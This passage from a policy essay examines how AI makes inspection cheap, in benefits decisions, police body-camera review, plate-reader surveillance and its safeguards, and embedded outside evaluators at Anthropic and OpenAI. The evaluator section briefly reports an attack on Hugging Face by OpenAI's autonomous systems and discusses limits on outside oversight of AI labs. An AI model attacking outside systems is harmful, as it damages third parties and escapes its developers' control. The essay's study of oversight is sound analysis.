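His second proposal covers software updates, which can change how an agency applies a rule without anyone amending it. An agency would have to give notice and an explanation when an update significantly changes the outcomes, the reasoning or the people affected. The threshold for a significant change is hard to set. Suppose an agency decides a million claims a year and gives notice only if the denial rate moves by two percentage points. An update that raises the rate by one point denies 10,000 more people a year without notice, and three such updates deny 30,000 more. If the agency compared each update with the last version it announced, it would have to give notice during the series, but still not for a single one-point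 update. Caputo is also unclear about which process an update requires. He describes the duty as lighter than the full comment process for a new rule, but also says that the ordinary process for amending rules should apply when an update changes the operative standard.

Under the third proposal, "deference to audit", courts would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had tested, documented and monitored its system and obtained independent verification. A challenger could still win by proving a specific flaw. Judges might defer to a bad audit, however, such as the quality check that overrated the human team in the Redgrave test of document review. The audit records would give challengers more information than the LinkedIn plaintiffs had, but few people applying for disability benefits can hire an expert to read them. Caputo wants auditors from outside the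 agency, such as inspectors general and Congress's Government Accountability Office, because an agency's own auditors may share its blind spots. He acknowledges that these bodies would need more technical capacity.

### Body-camera footage that nobody watched

Thousands of American police departments use body cameras but can review only a fraction of the footage, according to Arnold Ventures' *Can AI Improve the Use of Police Body-Worn Cameras?* If 220 officers each record three hours on 200 shifts a year, they produce 132,000 hours of video, which would take 73 people working full time to watch. An officer who knows that most footage goes unwatched has little reason to behave differently on camera.

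Truleo's software transcribes body-camera recordings and rates what officers say. NHPR's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* (2024) describes how the police chief of Alameda, California, looked up a traffic stop and found that the software had credited the officer with a "high degree of professionalism", partly for quickly explaining the reason for the stop. A review based on transcripts can cover every recorded word, but it will probably miss a shove that nobody mentions, and it can't cover an encounter that the officer didn't record.

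Controlled trials of AI review have found modest improvements in police conduct. *Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (2026) reports randomised trials in two large agencies. In the agency under a consent decree, a court-enforced agreement to reform, AI review significantly reduced substandard conduct. In the other, which had no outside oversight, highly professional encounters became more frequent.

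*AI, body-worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers* describes a six-month trial in two Arizona departments. Officers randomly assigned to Truleo earned more top ratings for professionalism, but the difference was not statistically significant. Use of force fell significantly in one department. It also fell in some analyses of the combined data, but that result was sensitive to a correction for testing many outcomes at once.

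Truleo itself produced the professionalism ratings in the Arizona trial. An officer who learns to explain every stop aloud may score better without treating anyone more fairly. The use-of-force figures are more informative because they don't depend on how the software rates what an officer says.

The largest reported change was in Aurora, Colorado, where the software reviewed every minute of footage. Incidents of inappropriate language, such as profanity, insults and threats, fell by 57% among 220 officers over six months, according to The Denver Post's *Aurora police ended AI review of body cameras*. Aurora was also under a consent decree, so it may be one of the two agencies in the larger trials, and its results may not be independent of theirs. The city let its one-year, $250,000 contract lapse months before the findings came out.

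*Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work*, a civil-liberties evaluation of Truleo, calls for independent tests of the claimed benefits, democratic approval before a department uses such software, and continuing public input. Body cameras record victims and bystanders, often in their homes, so software that analyzes a full day of an officer's footage also analyzes what these people say.

Police unions have tended to object to software that constantly monitors officers. Supervisors could use it to punish remarks no one would otherwise have looked for, and it may misread sarcasm or an officer repeating someone else's insult. Many departments presumably wrote their rules on swearing when almost nobody watched the footage, so, like speed limits that were rarely enforced, the rules may be too strict to apply every time. A department could answer much of this objection by using the software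 to detect threats and force and ignoring mild language.

Outsiders with access to footage have looked for problems that a chief who reads only professionalism scores could miss. In Wisconsin, the defence lawyer Jessa Nicholson Goetz obtained 40 hours of video from a police department. MIT Technology Review's *AI was supposed to make police bodycams better. What happened?* (2024) reports that AI helped to find evidence for her motion to dismiss the case, and that the motion accused the department of acting in bad faith. University of Michigan's *AI analysis of police body-camera footage raises Constitutional concerns, racial disparities* reports that university researchers analysed thousands of recordings and found that officers had underreported stops, treated racial groups differently and often used unclear language when asking for consent to a search.

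### Outside evaluators at AI companies

AI companies produce enormous records of their own conduct, but until recently outside evaluators mostly tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some dangers arise while a company is still training a model or using it internally. Its example is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Apollo tests models for safety and was itself seeking to work as an embedded evaluator. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has.

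Anthropic's arrangement began in October. Six people from the nonprofit METR work inside the company, which can't veto their conclusions (Boero (2026), *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). The company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes (2026), *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*). Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

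METR's first report under these terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe what was missing, so readers know how much they can't check. This matters because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

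On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of these agreements. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes further terms.

| Assessor | Access | Limits on publication |
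|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | "Employee-like", for six people | Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for six people over four months | OpenAI can request redactions, though not just because a finding is unfavourable; what employees say needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts, for six weeks | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

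METR will also examine OpenAI's largest training run using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work.

Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't pre-approved. Von Arx argues that outsiders learn from employees what they are missing. OpenAI responds that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and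 that it expects these relationships to deepen.

Limits on access and disclosure are a bigger obstacle here than reading time. Anthropic has already used software to scan 481 million of its own logs, and Transluce may bring its own tools to OpenAI. But Transluce can't read a file that OpenAI declines to share, however fast its tools are, and it can't tell the public what it learns about an internal-only model. It can publish a list of its requests and OpenAI's answers. Interpreting ambiguous evidence still takes scarce expert time, but additional experts would also need permission to see the evidence.

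The prospect of outside inspection has already been useful, since preparing logs for METR led Anthropic's staff to the fourth cybersecurity incident.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal powers, while METR is there at the company's invitation. Gyges wrote a month before the arrangement began. METR has since been candid about Anthropic's redactions, and this is some reassurance about its independence but doesn't give it any authority.

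### Surveillance that needs fewer people

Governments also gain from cheap inspection, and may need far fewer people to do it. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989. A common estimate adds 189,000 informants, though historians dispute the number. By those figures, about one in 60 of the country's roughly 16 million people worked for the Stasi or informed for it.

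Each of those people could refuse an order, leak a file or simply do the job badly. Suppose each full-time employee had a one-in-10,000 chance of leaking something important in a given year. A staff of 91,000 would produce about nine leaks a year, while 50 people running an automated system would produce one every 200 years. (Real leaks are less regular, since one defector can encourage others.)

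Tokson (2025), in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, argues that automation removes this check because a ruler has to win over fewer officers, automated systems carry out orders that people might refuse, and fewer employees remain who could expose abuses. His example of refusal is South Korea in 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to take over the National Assembly. Staff and legislators barricaded the doors, and the soldiers did not fire. One soldier pointed his rifle at an opposition spokeswoman, then backed down when she asked whether he was ashamed. Tokson also cites early evidence that fewer people protest after public-safety agencies acquire AI surveillance.

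The Stasi's history suggests that human participation is a weaker check on surveillance than on violence. Its staff opened letters and kept files for four decades, and few defected. People seem more willing to refuse an order to shoot a crowd than an order to read someone's mail. But a single leak can matter a great deal. The public learned of the NSA's recordings in the Bahamas from documents that one contractor, Edward Snowden, copied.

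Automated surveillance still needs engineers and suppliers, and some of them may refuse to help. But when Anthropic refused, the Pentagon could still turn to other companies. A developer can also train a model to decline certain orders, which helps only if the government can't replace or retrain the model. Having to check false alarms won't hold back a regime that wants to frighten people, since it may be content to punish some of them by mistake.

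### Who gains from the same tool

The pessimistic claim is that AI strengthens whoever already holds the records, and there is good reason to expect this. An archive that nobody could review was of limited use even to its owner. A police department with 132,000 hours of unwatched video, for example, knew little more about its officers' habits than the public did. AI makes that archive useful, but at first only to the department, because outsiders with the same software don't have the footage.

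But the claim is too strong as a general rule. Outsiders who get the records may gain more from AI than the owner does, because they previously had the least money to spend on reading them. The Wisconsin defence team is one example, and a worker who can afford to search an employer's emails would be another. AI therefore makes a right to see records more valuable, and the public gains mainly where it has that right.

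The right to inspect has to hold even when the institution objects. A criminal defendant can ask a judge to order a police department to hand over video, whereas Transluce needs OpenAI's consent. Inspectors also need a way to check whether they have received everything, such as comparing the number of recordings with the number of police dispatches.

Inspectors also need staff and computing power that they control. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI provides the computing power, devices and workspace and must approve the staff. These terms protect confidential material and don't show that OpenAI will interfere, but they make the assessment depend on the company's continued cooperation. A public body inspecting an AI company may face a further problem if the best available tool for reading the records is that company's own model.

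Finally, somebody must be able to act on the findings. METR can publish a warning about Anthropic but can't order the company to change anything. A court can exclude evidence or set aside an agency's decision. Tokson suggests local civilian boards that could decide which crimes police AI may look for, review complaints and approve or reject whole programmes. Without access to the system's logs, such a board would have to rely on the police department's account of how well the software works.

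## Which protections to write into law, and how

When inspection becomes cheap, lawmakers can rebuild the old protection as an explicit rule, change it, or let it lapse. Four questions help them choose:

1. What did the cost of inspection protect, and for whom?
2. Does that interest deserve protection now?
3. Who gains if the protection lapses?
4. Which rule would protect the interest however cheap inspection becomes?

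Before cameras could read number plates, a police officer who wanted to know where a car had been had to follow it or ask around. That effort protected car thieves as well as drivers whom nobody suspected, but only the unsuspected drivers' interest in travelling unrecorded still deserves protection. If the protection lapses, crime victims benefit, but officers can also misuse the cameras, for example to follow a former girlfriend. A rule that compares each plate with a list of stolen cars and deletes the plates that don't match would protect ordinary drivers even if cameras and software were free.

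The table applies the same questions to seven areas.

| Area | What the cost protected | Who gains if nothing replaces it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public records about private people | Old mistakes, from idle and commercial searchers | Data brokers, employers and stalkers, but also reporters | Rebuild for compilations that governments hold, because individuals can't restore obscurity themselves; give access to people who show a good reason |
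| Police tracking | The movements of people nobody suspects | Police and crime victims, but also officers with private motives | Rebuild with warrants and early deletion; include purchased data, or agencies can pay to avoid the warrant |
| Intelligence database queries | Americans whose messages no analyst had time to read | Intelligence agencies | Rebuild with a warrant for reading contents, including through a language model's answers |
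| Discovery | The producing side's money, and the privacy of employees and outsiders | People with small claims, but also opponents who want leverage | Change: let the objection to expense shrink as the expense does, but limit access to phones and outsiders' data separately |
| Audit samples | Auditors' time and, by accident, investors, because staff couldn't predict the sample | Investors, if fuller tests find more; dishonest managers, if the tests are predictable | Let lapse for mechanical tests, but require a small random sample that auditors trace to outside sources |
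| Fines | Most violators, who never paid | Victims of violations, and governments that keep the money | Change: reset the fines before automating detection |
| AI logs | Customers whose conversations nobody could read, and companies whose mistakes nobody could find | Companies, and the public if monitors catch dangerous behaviour | Rebuild for customers by deleting unflagged text; let lapse for internal test logs, which involve almost no private people |

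Several verdicts are split because a single obstacle to inspection protected more than one interest. The verdict on public records is the least certain. Carrying it out would require an act of Congress, because a 1989 Supreme Court decision bars federal agencies from considering why someone wants a record. If agencies could consider the reason, officials might favour requesters they like.

### Rules about who may look, and how often

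Prior authorization makes an inspector persuade somebody else before looking, so it can stop even the first improper search. The proposed Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026 would require a warrant to read Americans' messages in the Section 702 database. ARI, a policy group that supports the bill, writes in *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026) that agents could still check without a warrant whether a person appears in the database. This addresses much of the complaint that analysts need to run a query before they have probable cause. In an emergency, defined as an "imminent threat of death or serious bodily harm", agents could read the messages first and justify doing so to the surveillance court and Congress within 14 days.

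The free check itself reveals something, since a match suggests contact with a foreign target. Warrants also depend on judges having time to read the applications. If software drafts thousands of applications, judges may approve them as readily as users approve an AI agent's requests.

A cap limits how many inspections a person or agency may make, so they must again choose what to inspect. Norway's monthly limit on tax-list searches is an example. The Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* describes an officer in Lufkin, Texas, who allegedly ran more than 10,000 searches on a former girlfriend and her acquaintances, and an officer in Little Rock who searched for his ex-girlfriend's plates 28 times in 10 days. A cap of 100 searches a month would have blocked most of the Lufkin searches but none of those in Little Rock, where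 a limit on repeated searches for one plate would have worked better.

Officers can evade a personal cap on searches by borrowing a login, as one in Indianapolis allegedly did to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times. A cap must count the people searched rather than the questions asked, because one question to a language model can cover everyone in a database.

### Rules about use and deletion

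A purpose limit allows inspection only for certain reasons. Oregon's 2026 law on plate readers lets police from other states get information "relevant to the law enforcement purpose" but not "unrestricted or ongoing access", according to OPB's *A new Oregon law regulates police use of license plate readers* (2026). Ban the Cams, a campaign site, reports in *Washington adds safeguards for Flock cameras* (2026) that Washington State's new law restricts plate readers to uses such as investigating felonies and gross misdemeanours, recovering stolen vehicles and finding missing people.

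Software can record the purpose an officer states but can't tell whether it is true. A rule that binds one agency also may not restrict others that can access the same records. *Opacity as Constitutional Capacity* (Alston and Carugati, 2026) cites a lawsuit alleging that Oregon's state police let federal immigration authorities query state databases for years, despite the state's sanctuary law.

Deleting data protects people even when a searcher would lie about their purpose. Washington requires police to delete license plate data after 21 days unless it is evidence, and Oregon's limit is 30 days, according to the American Immigration Council and IRIS's *Oregon Regulates Automatic License Plate Reader Data*. Kentucky allows 90 days, with exceptions for investigations and preserved evidence (BillTrack50 (2026)). In August 2026 Flock Safety, the largest supplier, announced that it would cut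 its standard retention period from a month to a week, and said about 90% of searches already happened within a week of collection. At 20 billion scans a month, about 20 billion are available at any time under a 30-day limit, 4.7 billion under a seven-day limit and 1.3 billion under a two-day limit.

Exceptions can undo much of the benefit of limits on how long data is kept. Flock will keep data longer when a search is tied to a case number. The ACLU (2026) recommends deletion after 48 hours and warns that the network could keep more data than before if this feature preserves everything a search touches.

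Some systems can report defined violations and immediately discard everything else. The ACLU's *Automatic License Plate Reader Privacy Model Bill* (2026) would ban government plate readers except for uses such as "the comparison of captured plate data with hot list data", where a hot list is a list of wanted vehicles. Similarly, a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof lets a person prove one fact, such as being over 18, without revealing a date of birth.

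But lawmakers can expand the list of violations later, and the ACLU's own list includes unregistered and uninsured vehicles. Alston and Carugati add that a less intrusive check may meet less resistance, so governments may check more things. Even if only one scan in a million falsely matched the list, 20 billion scans a month would produce 20,000 false alerts. *The Digital Panopticon* (Fox 2026) describes a Colorado driver whom police stopped repeatedly because cameras misread his plate.

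### Rules about penalties

Fines that lawmakers set when police caught few violators need to be reset when software catches most of them. A statute could suspend the old fine for automatically detected violations until the legislature sets a new one. But few governments measured the old detection rate, and a city that keeps the revenue has an incentive to leave the fine high. Sending the revenue to a fund the city doesn't control would weaken that incentive.

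With a threshold, the system ignores trivial breaches. This works well for a driver two miles an hour over the limit, but once drivers learn the threshold, they may treat it as the real limit. People can also split a large violation into small ones, as a dishonest manager can split a false sale into several smaller ones. The rule should therefore add related breaches together before applying the threshold, but a continuous hour of speeding should still be charged as one offence, not 500.

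Requiring a human decision before any penalty brings back someone who can hear an explanation. Michigan's law against computer-only fraud findings does this. But the state also reversed many findings that had gone to an investigator, so a person's approval alone isn't enough. A better rule would make the agency prove its case, give the accused a real chance to answer and limit each reviewer's caseload. If a proper review takes half an hour, one person can decide about 14 cases in a seven-hour day, so a log showing 300 decisions by one reviewer in a day would be good evidence that the cases weren't properly reviewed.

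### Making inspection slow on purpose

When AI makes inspection cheap, lawmakers could deliberately make it slower or more expensive again instead of restricting it with a legal rule. *Desirable Inefficiency* (Ohm and Frankle, 2018) studies systems that engineers made slower or more wasteful than necessary to protect a value such as fairness. The stock exchange IEX delays trades by 350 microseconds by sending every order through a 38-mile coil of fibre-optic cable. The delay is meant to stop high-speed traders from jumping ahead of others. The iPhones the paper describes imposed no wait for the first four wrong passcodes, a minute for the fifth and an hour for the ninth. These waits kept thieves to a few guesses while barely affecting forgetful owners.

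Ohm and Frankle offer this as a practical answer to Surden's problem, because a regulator can adjust an artificial obstacle until it resembles the one technology removed. They propose a compulsory delay called "a server on Mars", after the four minutes or more that a radio signal needs to get there and back. If face-recognition apps took that long to answer, a stalker couldn't identify a stranger walking past, but people could still use the apps to sort their photographs. Google could likewise wait four minutes before showing a link that someone wanted forgotten, so that patient researchers would find it but most other people wouldn't.

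Delay is less effective against mass inspection. A million searches that each take four minutes would take 7.6 years if an agency had to run them one after another, but only four minutes if it ran them all at once. The regulator would also have to limit simultaneous searches, which amounts to a cap.

Regulators could instead make computers do pointless calculations, as Bitcoin does. Ohm and Frankle point out that this works without a central body, whereas a tax needs one to collect it. But a police database already has a central operator, who can count searches or charge for them without wasting electricity.

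A deliberate inefficiency also has to survive people who want to remove it. Ohm and Frankle write that "the world resists desirable inefficiency", and they suggest building it into hardware, since nobody can remove 38 miles of cable by changing software. In 2016 the US government tried to force Apple to write software that would defeat an iPhone's protections. Alston and Carugati recount that the dispute ended without a ruling when the FBI got into the phone with another company's help. The protections failed on that phone, but Apple's resistance kept them in place for other customers.

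IEX and Apple can sell their delays to customers as a benefit. A delay on police searches would have few defenders, because most people never learn that an officer wanted to look them up. Police, meanwhile, could point to a kidnapping in which minutes mattered. If the delay were adjustable, an official could also cut it to almost nothing without repealing the law. Norway's searchable tax lists are a more encouraging example. The login requirement and the ban on anonymous searches have both lasted more than a decade, perhaps because taxpayers can see who looked them up.

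The delay should apply to the records, not to the AI model, because anyone who already has a copy can read it with a model on their own computer, where no regulator controls the speed.

### Logs, and who reads them

A log records who searched, when and for what stated reason. Critics object that logs record abuse without preventing it. Robert Frommer, a lawyer quoted in Institute for Justice's *Public Interest Law Firm Releases New Page Tracking License Plate Reader Abuse* (2026), says that checking logs and requiring supervisors' approval would at most catch some abusers "after the fact, when the damage has already been done". His organisation is suing two cities over plate readers and wants a warrant requirement.

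The evidence from plate readers mostly supports the critics. A Washington Post investigation found that at least 50 officers had been charged with misusing Flock's tools, according to The Record's *Flock tightens privacy controls amid scandals over officer abuse*. Logging their searches didn't stop them. Of the dozens of stalking cases the Institute for Justice collected, only a few first came to light through internal investigations, while most emerged after victims complained. In Milwaukee, the people an officer had allegedly tracked nearly 180 times found out by looking up their plates on a website that publishes police search logs. In *Sunlight for the Surveillers*, van Pelt, who publishes the website, says readers also found a suspected stalker in Joplin whom 14 months of agency oversight had missed.

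The reasons officers log for searches are often useless. The ACLU cites an analysis of 11.4 million nationwide Flock searches in which more than 14% of the reasons (about 1.6 million) were just the word "investigation". Officers also learned that the system would accept "hehehe". Public exposure may make the logs even less informative, because after a Texas officer caused a scandal by recording that a search was for a woman who "had an abortion", other officers had an incentive to write less.

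Police logs were a weak deterrent because hardly anyone had time to read them. Paper court files were private for much the same reason. Security Systems News describes the traditional audit as "manual, tedious, and reactive". Software can now read every entry. In April 2026, Flock launched Audit Assistance, which looks for unusual patterns, such as one officer searching for the same plate under several case numbers. Kantra (2026) reports that the sheriff of Bibb County, Georgia, credited the tool with uncovering misuse by three deputies. Flock will require all customers to use it by the end of 2026 and will suspend a flagged user's account while the agency investigates.

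Suspension partly answers the objection, because it could stop an officer after a few dozen searches instead of 10,000. But the first search still succeeds, and one search may be enough to find someone who is hiding. Nobody outside Flock has measured how much abuse the tool misses. The ACLU observes that the recent arrests are consistent with the tool catching either 95% of abusers or 5%.

An audit of 115,578 searches by Atlanta police flagged about 79 of them, or 0.07%, for further review (Abusaid, 2026, *Flock audit finds dozens of questionable searches by Atlanta police officers*). If an independent reviewer checked 300 of the unflagged searches at random and found nothing wrong, the rest could still include about 1,150 improper ones. Inspectors could learn more by planting searches that imitate stalking and counting how many the auditing tool caught.

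Who reviews the warnings matters as much as the software. Flock's tool sends its warnings to the agency's own administrators. In Creve Coeur, Illinois, the police chief allegedly used the cameras to watch his ex-wife and told other officers to track her. An outside body should receive the warnings as well, because an agency's leaders may be the ones misusing the cameras.

A warrant requirement would block the first search, but judges would need about 19,000 hours to review Atlanta's searches at ten minutes each. Requiring warrants only for data more than a week old would remove about 90% of that work, if Flock's figure for recent searches holds in Atlanta. But that rule wouldn't stop most stalkers, who usually want to know where someone is now, so recent data still needs automated log review.

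Victims could also help more if police had to tell people about searches, after a delay long enough to protect an investigation. Publishing complete logs is a crude way to do this because everyone can see which plates the police looked up. In van Pelt's *Who Watches the Watchers?*, the publisher defends the practice and criticises the ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation for seeking laws against it. Notifying each driver privately would avoid much of that conflict.

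### Courts, legislatures or engineers

Courts can protect people even when a majority accepts surveillance of them, and they can act when a legislature won't. But they have to wait for a case. *Chatrie* came after Google had moved the data out of police reach. Alston and Carugati add that court rulings and new statutes usually limit future collection without removing what agencies already hold. *Carpenter*, for example, restricted new requests for phone-location records, but agencies kept the records they had.

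Legislatures can act before any harm occurs and can write exact numbers, such as 21 days, that a court would struggle to justify, but they are often slow. At least 16 states considered license plate reader bills in 2025, and only Arkansas, Idaho and Virginia enacted them (News From The States, *Despite widespread interest, only 3 states passed license plate reader laws*, 2025). More states followed in 2026, including Connecticut, whose restrictions took effect on 1 October (Chen, *Automated License Plate Reader System Data Privacy Requirements and Breach Notification Laws*, 2026).

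Laws also need money and someone to enforce them. California's governor vetoed a 60-day deletion rule in 2025, partly because the budget had no money for the required audits, according to News From The States. He also feared that the rule would hinder cold-case investigations and searches for missing people. Oregon lets individuals sue companies that misuse license plate data, but a member of the group that worked on the law told the Capital Chronicle that a plaintiff would need "very powerful lawyers" willing to work for a share of the winnings.

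Technical design works fastest. A change to Flock's software can affect more than 7,000 organisations at once, and encryption protects messages without the need for a court ruling. But a company can reverse its design, and people can't protect themselves from every kind of inspection. Drivers, for example, can't encrypt their number plates. Flock agreed with Senator Wyden to filter out searches of Oregon data related to abortion or immigration, but he later called the agreement "meaningless" because officers could easily get round the filters.

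#### Drift as abdication

Alston and Carugati argue that voters and their representatives should make the choice. They call what a state can observe and act on "legibility", and the privacy people actually have from the state "opacity". New tools can raise legibility long before any correction is made. For example, the US government was collecting phone records in bulk by 2006, the public learned of it in 2013, and Congress replaced the programme in 2015.

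Alston and Carugati also argue that opacity tends to shrink even if courts and legislatures err equally often towards too much privacy and too little. Lawmakers can easily relax a rule that is too strict, but a rule that is too lax leaves behind data and convictions that a later rule seldom undoes. If new tools arrive ever faster, corrections fall further behind. A society that lets this happen through police purchases and administrative habit, they write, "has not struck a balance but instead abdicated the choice". They don't say how much surveillance is right, but they would accept extensive surveillance if citizens had openly debated and chosen it.

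Defenders of the existing system can fairly say that elected councils and sheriffs approved many of the cameras, so voters had some say over those in their own towns. But few of those voters chose a searchable national network. The claim that errors persist is weaker where a law orders deletion, because deletion also removes data that agencies have already collected. Corrections may also eventually catch up. Plate readers spread nationwide in under a decade, but public opposition then led to cancelled contracts, shorter retention periods and several state laws.

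The argument is most persuasive on who should have to act. An agency can adopt a cheaper way of inspecting people, and those who object must organise, sue or get a law passed to stop it. Legislatures could reverse that burden by requiring agencies to get approval before they begin mass inspection. The Arizona State Senate's *Strike everything amendment to H.B. 2917, relating to government mass surveillance network* (2026) would require "authorization by the qualified electors" of the local area before police used a surveillance network. Courts would still need to protect minorities whom local voters were willing to put under surveillance, and engineers would have to build the deletion and logging that the law required.

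Approval should also expire, because a system that voters accept today may reveal much more after a software update. Inspection has to stop when the approval expires, whereas it continued after Section 702 lapsed.
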